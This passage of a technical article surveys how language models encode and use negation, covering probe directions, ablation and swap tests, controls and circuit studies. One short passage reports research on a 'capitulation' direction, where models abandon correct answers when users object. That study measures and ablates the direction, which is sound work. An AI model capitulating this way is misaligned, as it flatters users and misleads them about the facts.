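| Truth (g) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Association (p) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
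| Polarity (n, sign reversed) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Pooling the two polarities would hide the difference between association and polarity, because an association direction that ranks every true statement above every false one in one polarity, and does the reverse in the other, has a pooled truth AUROC of 0.5. A direction learned only from true facts and their negations would also fail this test, because it mixes g and n and so would still carry some information about truth within each polarity.

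Another check uses sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Open the window" and "Do not open the window". A direction that tracks polarity rather than truth should separate the two. A similar check uses statements the model can't verify, such as "The project is successful" when the text hasn't mentioned the project before. A direction that passes these tests would be separate from truth, but it could still just detect the word "not".

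A negation direction can also be perpendicular to one truth direction but not to another. Poulis and colleagues trained new probes after adding the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new truth directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones in much of the network. Anyone claiming that negation is separate from truth therefore needs to specify the prompt as well as the layer.

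### Sentiment

Sentiment overlaps with negation similarly, because "not good" is negative and "not bad" is fairly positive. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) learned a direction from words such as "incredible" and "horrible" that separated positive from negative words in ordinary text. They then tracked the scores of negated words along this direction through GPT2-small, using 27 examples like "You never fail" and "I don't like you". Between the first and tenth layers, the score changed sign in 96–100% of the examples, depending on how they found the direction. "Fail" went from negative to positive, and "like" went from positive to negative.

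If the pairs negate only positive words, such as "successful", δ will therefore include a fall in sentiment. Adding an equal number of pairs with negative words, such as "The project is late" and "The project is not late", should cancel most of that fall.

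## How can one test whether a model uses the direction?

A direction could separate negated from affirmative sentences for every cue, scope and truth value and still have no influence on what the model does next. To test for influence, researchers change the activation along the direction while the model runs and check whether the output changes as it would if the sentence's polarity had changed.

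### Removing, adding and swapping

Let v be the direction, with length 1, and let h be the activation. The number v·h is the activation's reading along v, and there are three common ways to change it:

| Intervention | New activation | New reading |
|---|---|---|
| Removing | h − (v·h)v | 0 |
| Adding | h + cv | v·h + c |
| Swapping | h + (v·s − v·h)v | v·s |

Here c is a strength that the researcher chooses, and s is the activation from the other sentence of the pair.

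In the toy example with v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), "The project is successful" has a reading of 1.9 and "The project is not successful" has a reading of 6.9. Removing the component along v turns both activations into (1.0, −0.64, 0.48), so later layers get the same input for both sentences. Changing the negated sentence's reading to 1.9 turns its activation into the affirmative one. Adding 5v to the affirmative activation turns it into the negated one.

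Removing the component along v tests whether the model needs it. If the model then treats "not successful" like "successful", it needed something along v to distinguish them. But removal sets both readings to zero. Neither sentence has a reading of zero, and in this example zero is much closer to the affirmative reading, so removal may push negated sentences towards the affirmative. Setting both readings to the midpoint, 4.4, would delete the same information without favouring either side.

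Adding a multiple c of v to the activations tests whether v is sufficient to produce negation. Nguyen and colleagues' steered translations are evidence about sufficiency. They do not show that the model uses v when it processes "not", because a large c can produce activations that no real sentence produces.

Swapping keeps the reading within its natural range and tests whether the difference along v accounts for the difference in output. A useful scale is the share of the natural effect:

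share = [F(after the swap) − F(original)] / [F(other sentence) − F(original)]

A share of 1 means the swap changed the output F as much as adding or deleting "not" did. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) uses a similar scale for removals and swaps.

### Why redundancy hides necessity

Removing a direction may have no effect even if the model uses it, as with the two redundant dimensions of the capped sum. Models can also compensate for the removal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite earlier evidence of backup components that are normally inactive but start working when a researcher disables another component.

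The model can also recover the negation from the sentence itself. If a researcher removes the negation direction only at "successful", later words can still get information about "not" through attention. If the researcher removes it at only one layer, a later layer can write the signal again. Eftekharizadeh therefore proposes interpreting a failed test only as "not established" for the direction, location and output tested.

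In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) looked for redundancy by subtracting several latents at once. In Qwen3-1.7B, subtracting any one of three latents left recipes and tyre-changing instructions readable. When they subtracted all three at the same strength, some answers kept a recipe template but filled it with invented codes.

Some of this difference arises because the joint edit was 1.9 times as long. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen matched the edits by how much they distorted the activations, the codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers for the joint edit, 1 of 90 for a single latent and 6 of 2,400 for random directions. Five other sets of three latents, matched for edit size, produced no codes in 360 answers. So these three latents seem to matter together, but the gap between the joint and single edits is statistically uncertain.

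A more thorough removal test takes out every direction from which a probe can read the concept. Celikkanat and colleagues did this with BERT's traces of negation, but they measured only whether new probes still worked. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how the removal changes the model's behaviour. Eftekharizadeh describes two controls for this method. One removes the same number of random directions, and the other restores the removed property to check that its loss caused the change in behaviour.

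Ravichander and colleagues showed in the same year that a probe can be accurate on information that is present only incidentally, which is a reason to run such tests. For example, a network trained to sort sentences by topic doesn't need negation, but a probe may still detect "not" in its vectors because training didn't penalise keeping it.

### Reversing the polarity of BERT's verbs

Moving a vector along one direction is a restrictive edit. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2025), in *Polarity inversion operators in PLM*, trained small non-linear networks to reverse a verb's polarity while keeping all its other information. They used BERT-large and about 15,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, similar to "Sam will buy a new car" and "Sam will not buy a new car". One network, the Negator, learned to turn the vector of an affirmative verb into the vector of the same verb after "not", and another, the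 Affirmator, learned the reverse. None of the test verbs appeared in training.

A probe trained only on real vectors, on which it was about 96% accurate, classified 99.9% of the edited vectors as having the reversed polarity. The networks therefore learned something about polarity that carries over to new verbs.

They were less successful at keeping everything else. The table compares vectors with the target, which is BERT's real vector for the verb with the opposite polarity. The last column measures how much the resulting word predictions differ:

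| Vector compared with the target | Mean cosine | Mean squared error | Divergence of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unedited | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| After the Negator | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| After the Affirmator | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.66 |

By all three measures, the unedited vectors were closer to the target than the edited ones. The edited vectors were still much closer than those of other words in the same sentence, which had a mean cosine of 0.50, and their most likely predicted word matched the target's in more than 80% of cases. But the networks clearly changed more than polarity.

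Kletz and colleagues also tested whether applying the Negator to an already negated verb makes it affirmative, just as negating a statement twice restores it in logic. The probe still classified 99.9% of these verbs as negated, so the Negator sets polarity to negative rather than reversing it.

They take this as a sign that BERT's embeddings do not represent negation in a fully compositional way. This evidence is weak, because the Negator was given only affirmative verbs in training and had no chance to learn how to handle negated ones. The double-negation sentences described earlier would be a better test of BERT itself.

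Finally, Kletz and colleagues tested whether the edit affects BERT's predictions. They retrained the Negator on hidden words and applied it just before BERT predicts the missing word in sentences such as "A beagle is not a type of …", where BERT's first choice is "dog". Without the Negator, BERT's first choice in 2.7–57.7% of negated sentences, depending on which of four sets of facts was used, was the word that makes the affirmative sentence true. Applying the Negator once lowered this range only to 2.4–54.5%, but applying it five times lowered it to 0.8–19.8%.

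The five applications also damaged BERT's predictions, such as by making it complete "Birds cannot" with "property". Almost any edit that damages the vector enough will make "dog" less likely, so the lower error rate would be stronger evidence if random edits of the same size did not produce it. Kletz and colleagues conclude that the method can't be used to improve BERT's handling of negation. Because the edit comes after BERT's last layer, it also can't show whether earlier layers use polarity.

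### A swap can open a path the model doesn't use

Suppose that dimension 1 is 2 in negated sentences and 0 in affirmative ones, but later layers ignore it. The output F equals the value of dimension 2, h₂, which is always 0. Swapping either dimension between a negated and an affirmative sentence leaves F at 0.

Swapping along v = (0.71, 0.71) changes the affirmative activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the negated sentence has a reading of 1.41 and the affirmative one has a reading of 0. F rises to 1. The swap has used a difference that the model ignores to activate a normally dormant dimension, so v only appears to carry negation. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

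They expect this illusion to be common inside MLPs, because many directions in an MLP's hidden units have no effect on its output. They tested GPT-2 on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. They searched for directions where a swap changed the model's answer. One such direction, in an MLP, seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed very little to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream whose role was supported by further experiments, and they argue that swaps there are less prone to the illusion.

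One check from Makelov et al. (2023) splits the direction v into a part that the next matrix ignores and a remainder, then repeats the swap with the remainder alone. If the effect mostly disappears, they suspect an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a good direction can fail this check.

Their example is a network that turns a number x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third dimension carries the number to the output, so the right direction is (0, 0, 1). Copying the value along this direction from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. The remainder of this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping with the remainder instead gives an output of only 1.8.

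That result depends on leaving the remainder at its length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1. In this network, rescaling raises the output to 5, so the direction passes, although they expect rescaling to make the problem worse. But (0.71, 0.71, 0), which Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, also passes with rescaling and fails without it, so neither version of the check distinguishes the two directions here.

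Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Swaps in the MLPs produced the expected name at most 4.2% of the time, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% right on the task. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

For negation, a simple precaution is to also swap the component's whole activation. In the two-dimensional example, this gives (2, 0) and leaves F at 0, which exposes the problem. Choosing the direction without looking at the output also helps. The mean paired difference δ gives no weight to a dimension whose average does not change, so it would not combine the two dimensions in the example. Probe weights are riskier because, as in the formality example, they can include dimensions that negation does not shift.

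### A significant direction may do nothing

Aamir and Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, compared how well directions predict a behaviour with what happens when they are removed. The behaviour was capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Their directions were mean differences between cases where the model switched to a wrong answer and cases where it kept the right one, always comparing cases with the same question. They then removed each direction at every layer and tested the model on new questions:

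| Model | AUROC | Threshold from shuffled labels | Change in wrong switches (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

All three directions did better than their shuffled baselines, but only the third clearly affected behaviour. Aamir and Adil conclude that a probe's quality, not its statistical significance, predicts causal relevance.

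The first half of that conclusion rests on three directions, each from a different model. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes −4.8, so its direction could matter as much as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama result excludes an effect that large, but 13% of that model's answers degenerated into repetition whether or not the direction was removed. The results support the claim that a significant direction can be inert more strongly than the claim that directions start to matter between 0.71 and 0.78.

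Even a very accurate direction can have a tiny effect. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, then asked them to explain their answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the directions for the named option accounted for about 95% of the variance in how activations changed when the sentence named a different option. Removing them at the last token before the model's answer changed the next-word probabilities at the start of the explanation only 0.28% as much as naming a different option in the sentence did. The model could still have read the option from the question, so redundancy may have hidden an effect here too.

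*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) makes a similar point about sparse autoencoder latents in two small Pythia models. It linked each latent to the next word that was most over-represented when the latent was active. To pass, a latent had to make its word more than four times as common as usual. All 16 deliberately meaningless latents failed, so the criterion seemed good.

The paper then removed 405 of the latents that had passed, one at a time. For 45% of them, removal hurt prediction of the linked word significantly more than prediction of other words. The same was true of 0.5% of control latents, which had similar activity but different linked words. Passing the first test was therefore evidence of what a latent does, but did not establish it.

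The other 55% may still be relevant. In one of the two models, removing directions that should have affected a chosen word often had the wrong relative effect, so the removal test was unreliable there. Also, 70% of the latents had the expected effect either when removed or when activated where they were normally inactive.

### Does the label describe what steering does?

Researchers usually label a latent by the texts that activate it most, then check the label by steering at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered at several strengths in both directions. They selected the latents in Qwen3-1.7B by comparing answers to introspective questions with answers to practical ones. The largest difference for any latent was 22 times the average maximum across 200 shuffles of the labels, and no shuffle matched it.

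This did not guarantee that the selected latents were labeled correctly. One of them, not the one with the largest difference, was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts". Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. If the label was right, adding the latent's direction should have kept that figure high, but it fell to 34.4% at medium strength and 0% at high strength. At medium strength, the model often switched to a contemplative, philosophical voice.

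Most of those answers were repetitive, so some of the change was damage. A latent in Gemma-2-2B with a similar label gave a cleaner result. Subtracting it reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share that used "we" heavily from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 89% of the new answers had normal variety and no repeated phrases.

A latent labelled "negation" could mislead in the same way. Subtracting it might turn "is not successful" into "is successful" at one strength and into a vague or evasive sentence at another. A researcher who tried only the first strength would miss the second effect.

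### Controls for a negation direction

The most common control is a random direction of length 1, but this is often too weak. Removing a direction v from an activation h changes h by |v·h|, which depends on the direction. In 768 dimensions, this change is typically only 3.6% of the activation's length for a random direction. If it is 30% for the negation direction, removing that direction changes the activation about eight times as much, and the larger edit alone could explain a larger effect.

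A better random direction is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the activations, Σₓ, and scaled to length 1, so it tends to point where activations vary. The edits can still differ in size. In one of Eftekharizadeh's comparisons, edits along such directions were 1.9 times as large as those along the tested direction. In another, the edit along the tested direction was about 12 times as large as the edit along its control. It therefore helps to report the edit sizes or rescale the edits to match.

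Eftekharizadeh's strictest control was a direction fitted by the same procedure to shuffled labels. In Llama-3.2-3B, the real direction had a larger effect than the covariance-matched direction, but the shuffled-label direction reproduced 61–76% of the real direction's effect with edits of similar size. With only random directions as controls, the effect would have looked specific to the named option.

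If a coin toss decides each minimal pair's labels during shuffling, the signs rarely balance exactly, so the resulting direction keeps some of the negation shift common to the pairs. When that shift makes up 62% of the squared length of each pair's difference, as in the image-text encoders described earlier, it will typically still make up about 43% of the resulting direction's squared length. Removing that direction would therefore remove much of the negation signal. Reversing the labels in exactly half the pairs avoids this because the common shift cancels.

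Swaps need a control for the donor, the sentence that supplies the new value. When Eftekharizadeh copied whole activations from one stage of a run to another, the output moved by 0.194 with a donor that named the original option and by 0.189 with one that named a different option, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting a foreign activation. A test of negation compares a negated donor with an affirmative one, both taken from sentences about something else, and only the difference between their effects is evidence about polarity.

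The test sentences should also be new, with different topics and preferably different cues from those used to find the direction. The researcher should choose the layer and strength of the intervention before looking at the test sentences. In Eftekharizadeh's experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, one effect of removing a direction was clearly positive on a preliminary set of questions but indistinguishable from zero on the final test set.

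Finally, the edit should leave unrelated outputs unchanged. After a successful swap on "The project is not successful", the model should change its answer about whether the project succeeded, but still identify the sentence as being about a project and answer geography questions correctly. Its text should also remain fluent, though automatic checks can miss a loss of fluency. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that a standard detector of repeated words and very short answers reported no damage in text that had only about a third of its normal variety of words.

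## How do language models act on negation?

Zhou and colleagues tested six open models of about 7 billion parameters. They found evidence that when a model completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "frog", "not" has affected the computation but something else has outweighed its effect.

The researchers wrote 162 questions in four templates each, for a total of 648 pairs of prompts. In their example pair, the affirmative prompt has "indeed" where the negated one has "not", so both are the same length. Each pair has one answer that suits the affirmative prompt (y₊, such as "frog") and one that suits the negated prompt (y₋, such as "dog"). The researchers compared the two answers' logits at the end of the prompt. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities.

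Let Δ(P) be the logit of y₋ minus the logit of y₊ after prompt P. A model gets the negated prompt P₋ right if Δ(P₋) is positive. Sensitivity is a weaker requirement, because it compares P₋ with the affirmative prompt P₊:

sensitivity = share of pairs in which Δ(P₋) > Δ(P₊)

Suppose that "dog" and "frog" have logits of 4 and 10 after the affirmative prompt, and 7 and 8 after the negated one. Δ rises from −6 to −1. The model still prefers "frog", so it gets the negated prompt wrong, but the pair counts as sensitive. The results in percent were:

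| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, with late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Sensitivity is easy to achieve because any word that weakens the link between "amphibian" and "frog" would raise Δ. The word "indeed" may also raise it by strengthening that link in the affirmative prompt. Zhou and colleagues repeated the calculation 500 times with random answer tokens, and the average shift was significantly larger for the real answers. This shows that the shift is specific to those answers, but not that negation causes it. Replacing "not" with "possibly" would be a better control.

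OLMo-2's training history suggests that its near-50% accuracy on negated prompts is not the result of guessing. In snapshots taken during training, its accuracy on these prompts first fell sharply, then rose and levelled off. A model that was only guessing would have stayed near 50% throughout. The early fall suggests that OLMo-2 first learned a bias towards the affirmative answer, which its response to "not" later partly offset.

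### Shortcut heads

Each attention step contains several heads, which separately determine how much information to take from each earlier token. To disable heads, Zhou and colleagues restricted them to the first token and the current one. This is a fairly mild intervention because those two tokens already receive 64–80% of the last token's attention on average.

The last column of the table shows the results of disabling all attention heads from a certain layer onwards. In Llama, the best starting point was layer 17 of 32, by which point accuracy on affirmative prompts was already close to normal. The researchers conclude that some later heads, which they call shortcut heads, promote words that often accompany "amphibian" even when the prompt contains "not".

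The gains of 8 to 21 points are probably a little too high, because the best layer for each model was chosen on the same prompts. Even so, Llama got 32% of negated prompts wrong, down from 50%, so late attention explains only about a third of its errors.

Instructions such as "do not mention X" can create a similar conflict. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found that early layers suppress the forbidden word while a few attention heads in the middle layers amplify it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a suppressed concept is harder to recover from the activations than one that is simply mentioned, but much easier to recover than one that is absent.

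### From "not" to a negated meaning

Zhou and colleagues also traced how models produce the correct response, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used prompts of the form "X that is not Y is" and considered two hypotheses. The suppression hypothesis is that the model promotes examples of X and then lowers the scores of those that are Y. The construction hypothesis is that the model builds a representation of "not Y", which then promotes suitable answers.

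By layer 4, a classifier could detect "not" almost perfectly from the activation at the last token of Y. This activation may reflect only the nearby word rather than a negated meaning, as may the traces of "not" in BERT.

The model's answer depended on attention at a much later stage. Disabling attention at the prompt's last token, a few layers at a time, sharply reduced accuracy around layer 14, improved it around layer 17, and had little effect in much later layers. A second test replaced the attention outputs at the last token with those from the affirmative prompt and measured how often a correct answer became wrong. It also pointed to the middle layers.

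Nguyen and colleagues similarly found in their translation experiments that probes could decode polarity well across a wide range of layers, while adding or subtracting the negation direction worked best in a narrower range.

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to interpret what attention writes at the last token. This method treats an intermediate vector as if it were the model's final activation and calculates the logits it would produce. The promoted tokens included "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". A language model checked the ten most promoted tokens in each of layers 10 to 18. It found at least one related to "not Y" in over 80% of prompts, and found tokens related to Y among the most suppressed ones in over 30% of prompts. Both counts peaked at layer 14.

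The researchers conclude that construction is the more prominent mechanism. The 80% figure is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because one match among 90 tokens was enough to count. "An animal that is" might also promote mammals even without "not". Running the same count on affirmative prompts would show how many matches to expect without negation. Also, far more words are related to "not an amphibian" than to "amphibian", so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

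The method can also miss suppression. A head that normally promotes the wrong answer, "frog", could respond to "not" by promoting it less, and "frog" would then not appear among the most suppressed tokens.

### Which components favour the right answer?

Comparing the two prompts avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues do so for the MLPs with a method that they call contrastive attribution:

d = W(y₋) − W(y₊)

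C(x, P) = norm(x)·d

score = C(x, P₋) − C(x, P₊)

W(y) is the vector that the model multiplies by its final activation to get the logit of y. The component's output on the prompt is x, and "norm" is the model's final normalisation step. C is how much the component directly adds to the logit of "dog" relative to that of "frog". If an MLP contributes 0.5 after the negated prompt and −1 after the affirmative one, its score is 1.5. An MLP that contributes the same amount after both prompts scores zero. The score excludes a component's effects through later layers.

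They also compared the normal negated run with one with attention disabled. The MLPs that scored highest in both comparisons were roughly in layers 17 to 25. The researchers then applied the same formula to sparse autoencoder latents in those MLPs' outputs.

They inspected about 50 latents for each of roughly 20 prompts and found only 13 interpretable ones, across eight of the prompts. For the other prompts, the latents were not interpretable or the attribution went to the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. One latent promotes "Windows" and ".exe" in a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, and another promotes "metal" and "silver" for "not gases at room temp".

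These latents represent possible answers rather than negation, since one for Windows could presumably be just as active in an affirmative sentence about Windows.

Nguyen and colleagues had more success in the same model family because they looked for latents that signal polarity. A single latent might be able to do this, whereas the alternatives to "gas" or "open source" need different latents for each prompt. To find the Llama latent described earlier, they ranked latents in the residual stream by how much more active they were on negated sentences. This search found effective latents at only two of the layers they tested in Llama.

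### Repeating the original answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". They took questions from six benchmarks of facts, reasoning and images, and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". This gave 105,048 pairs. They then checked how often models repeated an answer that had been correct before the negation:

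| Model | Repeated the original answer (%) | New answers of the right type (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 60.9 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 52.6 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 37.4 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.1 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7 | 95.3 |

The second column covers only cases where the answer changed. For the Spain question, a new answer is of the right type if it names another city.

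These rates may overstate how often models fail to process negation. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat "not" as a mistake and answer the more likely question. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and clear, but didn't require them to sound natural.

When a question was negated, models repeated their original answer more often if they had been more confident in it. They also tended to overuse certain answers to negated questions, and were usually more likely to repeat an original answer if it was one of these.

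### A common shift at the last token

Yoon and colleagues then traced the effect of negation in cases where Gemma 3-12B gave a suitable new answer. They replaced the information passing between particular groups of tokens with the corresponding information from the other prompt, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between the new and original answers, as a share of the natural change between the two prompts.

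Replacing the information that passed directly from "not" to the last token moved the preference by only 1.3%. Replacing what went from "not" to words such as "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11 moved it by 15.1%, and replacing what went from those words to the last token in layers 22 to 25 moved it by 21.9%. Information about "not" therefore seems to reach the end of the prompt mainly through the words that "not" applies to, as in Zhou and colleagues' study.

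Negation shifts the last-token activations for different questions in a similar direction. At layer 22, the shifts had an average cosine of 0.853 with the mean shift. If the shifts are about equally long, the average cosine between two of them is about 0.73 (0.853²).

One oversized dimension may have inflated these figures. In the same model, Nguyen and colleagues found that a single dimension held 84–93% of the squared length of their negation directions. Setting it to zero reduced the average cosine between languages from 0.965 to 0.673, but changed the success rate of their interventions by only 0.5 percentage points on average. They measured the directions at layer 17 and at the negated verb or adjective, so the distortion could differ at layer 22 and the last token.

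The intervention results are better evidence for the common shift. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted the mean shift from Gemma 3-12B's activation at the last token, it returned to the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The effect varied widely between models:

| Model | Layer | Original answer before (%) | Original answer after (%) | Share of the natural change reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
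| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 13.8 | 40.1 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24 | 4.6 | 41.8 | 24.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24 | 19.6 | 19.7 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1 | 11.6 | 0.5 |

Layer 24 was probably too late for Llama, where the effect peaked at layer 13. In another test, on factual questions, removing the mean shift at layer 14 and at each step of the answer reversed 21% of the natural change. Layer 14 is close to where Zhou and colleagues found that attention mattered most in Llama. In Qwen3.5, an equivalent test at layer 16 reversed only 5%, so the mean shift matters much less there.

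Even in the Gemma models, about three quarters of the natural change remained. Some of it may depend on the question-specific part of each shift, and some on attention at other tokens.

### Suppressing "Madrid" and promoting "Paris"

The common shift can't itself specify a new answer, since the same shift appears for questions about capitals, colours and people. Yoon and colleagues therefore looked for later components that turn it into one. They ranked attention heads by how much their attention changed, and MLP neurons by attribution patching. They describe three steps in Gemma 3-12B:

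- Some heads retrieve less information about the original answer. Head 13 in layer 31, for example, pays less attention to "Spain".
- Other heads support the type of answer required, such as a city.
- MLP neurons promote favoured answers of that type, such as "Paris".

The top 1% of neurons in the later layers held 39.7% of the total positive attribution. If the scores had a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the top 1% would hold about 7%, so the attribution is quite concentrated. But on average, only 21.5% of the 256 neurons that ranked highest overall were also in the top 256 for a particular type of question, so they are not simply a fixed set of "not" neurons.

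Setting those 256 neurons to the values they take without negation reversed 24.7% of the change in preference, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. Doing the same for five selected heads reversed 21.4%, and for both sets together, 35.2%. The random neurons are a weak control, though, because their values probably changed less under negation.

To test the link between the selected components and the common shift, the researchers removed the shift and then restored the components to their normal values under negation. On two factual benchmarks, restoring these values reduced the rate at which Gemma 3-12B gave the original answer from 56.6% to 17.4%. This is good evidence that much of the shift's effect passes through those components.

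The components' roles are less distinct than the three steps suggest. Doubling the selected neurons' response to negation made the original answer about 3,900 times less likely on average, and the new answer about three times less likely. In this test, the neurons worked mainly by suppressing the original answer ("Madrid"), not by promoting the new one ("Paris"). One of the heads that support the type of answer also suppresses the original answer, since removing its output made that answer more likely.

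Yoon and colleagues also found a four-dimensional subspace for the type of answer and another for the choice within each type. They trained both on questions without negation, by searching for subspaces in which a swap changed the type or the choice. Negation mostly preserved the information about type and changed the information about choice. Within each type, it tended to shift the choice in the same direction, towards the model's favourite, whatever the original answer was. This explains how a favourite can help the model find a new answer but also make it repeat the original one.

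### Why does negation fail?

Zhou and colleagues attribute many failures to shortcut heads that counteract negation, whereas Yoon and colleagues emphasise that the suppression can be too weak. In Gemma 3-12B, head 13 in layer 31 normally gives words like "Spain" more than a third of its attention. Under negation, this share fell to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only to 17.2% when it failed.

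These explanations could describe the same heads. A head that still retrieves "Madrid" after a negated question is a shortcut head under one explanation and an insufficiently suppressed head under the other. But when Yoon and colleagues removed what five such heads took from the answer-related words, only 5.1% of Gemma 3-12B's repeated answers and 2.8% of Llama's changed. Doubling the selected neurons' response changed 41.4% and 36.3% respectively, though the new answers were not necessarily suitable.

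The small effect of the five heads doesn't rule out a larger role for late attention, because Zhou and colleagues disabled every head from layer 17 onwards in Llama. Disabling all of those heads on questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" would allow a more direct comparison.

It is also unclear whether models repeat confident answers because they retrieve them more strongly. Yoon and colleagues measured how much the selected heads supported the original answer when there was no negation. In all four models they examined, this support was no stronger in cases that later failed.

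They then trained Gemma 3-12B to exaggerate its own response to negation. If z is the vector of logits for the original question and z₋ is the one for the negated question, the training target is:

z + β(z₋ − z)

A β of 1 leaves the response unchanged. The researchers used the smallest β, up to 20, that put another answer ahead of the original by a required margin. This margin was larger when the model had been more confident. On five benchmarks not used for training, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, and 97.6% of the new answers were of the right type.

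Three standard training methods raised the first figure by at least as much, so the rise alone is weak evidence about the mechanism. But with two of them, only 53–58% of the new answers were of the right type, and the third made the model use far fewer different answers. Exaggerating the model's own response gave better results, which suggests that this response usually points towards suitable answers but is too small.

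### A study of GPT-2

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, trace negation to a few heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small. They used 12,000 pairs of sentences and this score for a target word t:

NES = log P(t | affirmative text) − log P(t | negated text)

They count a positive score as a failure. This seems backwards if t is the word that makes the affirmative sentence true, because "not" should make that word less likely. For sentences about capitals, the average score was 2.04 and they classified every pair as a failure, even though the model responded to "not" in every case.

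Disabling the selected heads raised the score. By the definition above, the target word became less likely after "not", so the heads had been supporting the affirmative answer. But inserting their activations from the affirmative sentence raised the score further, although those activations would be expected to make the target more likely. On a separate set of 360 sentence pairs, disabling the heads lowered the average score only from 0.762 to 0.755. The study is therefore weak evidence for a negation circuit in those layers.

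### A direction for "not" or a negated meaning?

The two larger studies probably explain successful negation differently partly because their prompts require different things. "A material that is not a gas" names the category to avoid and leaves a fairly specific set of alternatives, solids and liquids. "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't mention Madrid, so the model has to retrieve it, or at least the information that leads to it, and every other city in the world is a possible answer. A model can therefore build a useful representation of "not a gas", but for "not the capital of Spain" it may only be able to lower the score of "Madrid" and raise that of some other city.

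The common shift that Yoon and colleagues found is evidence for a direction that signals negation across many questions. This direction appears to trigger later steps without specifying their result. Such a direction also suits translation, because the model only has to carry the polarity into another language and doesn't have to produce an alternative. This may be why Nguyen and colleagues could reverse so many translations with one vector.

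Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that models can have both a general negation direction and a mechanism that depends on what is negated. In the early layers, one direction separates "not Y" from "Y" for many different phrases. By layer 14, attention promotes different words depending on Y, which a single direction couldn't do by itself.

Their interventions show that the model depends on attention in the middle layers, but not that it uses the negated meaning that the logit lens appears to reveal. One could test this by inserting the attention output for "a material that is not a gas" into the run on "a material that is not a metal". If the attention output contains the meaning of "not a gas", the model should become more likely to name solids and liquids, including metals. If it only signals negation, the model should still be unlikely to name metals.

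## Why can an embedding model encode negation and still ignore it?

In an image-text encoder, it is fairly easy to separate what an embedding contains from what it does, because the embedding can affect the result in only one way. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns an image into a vector v and another that turns a text into a vector t. Both vectors have length 1, and the score for a pair is their dot product:

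s = v·t

To search a collection, a user types a query and the system ranks the images by score.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested whether CLIP could choose the right caption for an image from four options. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative, but only 3% of the time when it was a negation. Guessing would give 25%, so CLIP must have been choosing wrong captions systematically. Most models often chose a caption that denied something visible in the picture. For a photograph of a dog, "This image does not include a dog" mentions a dog, so it matches the image better than "This image does not include a cat".

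### A small change in the query vector

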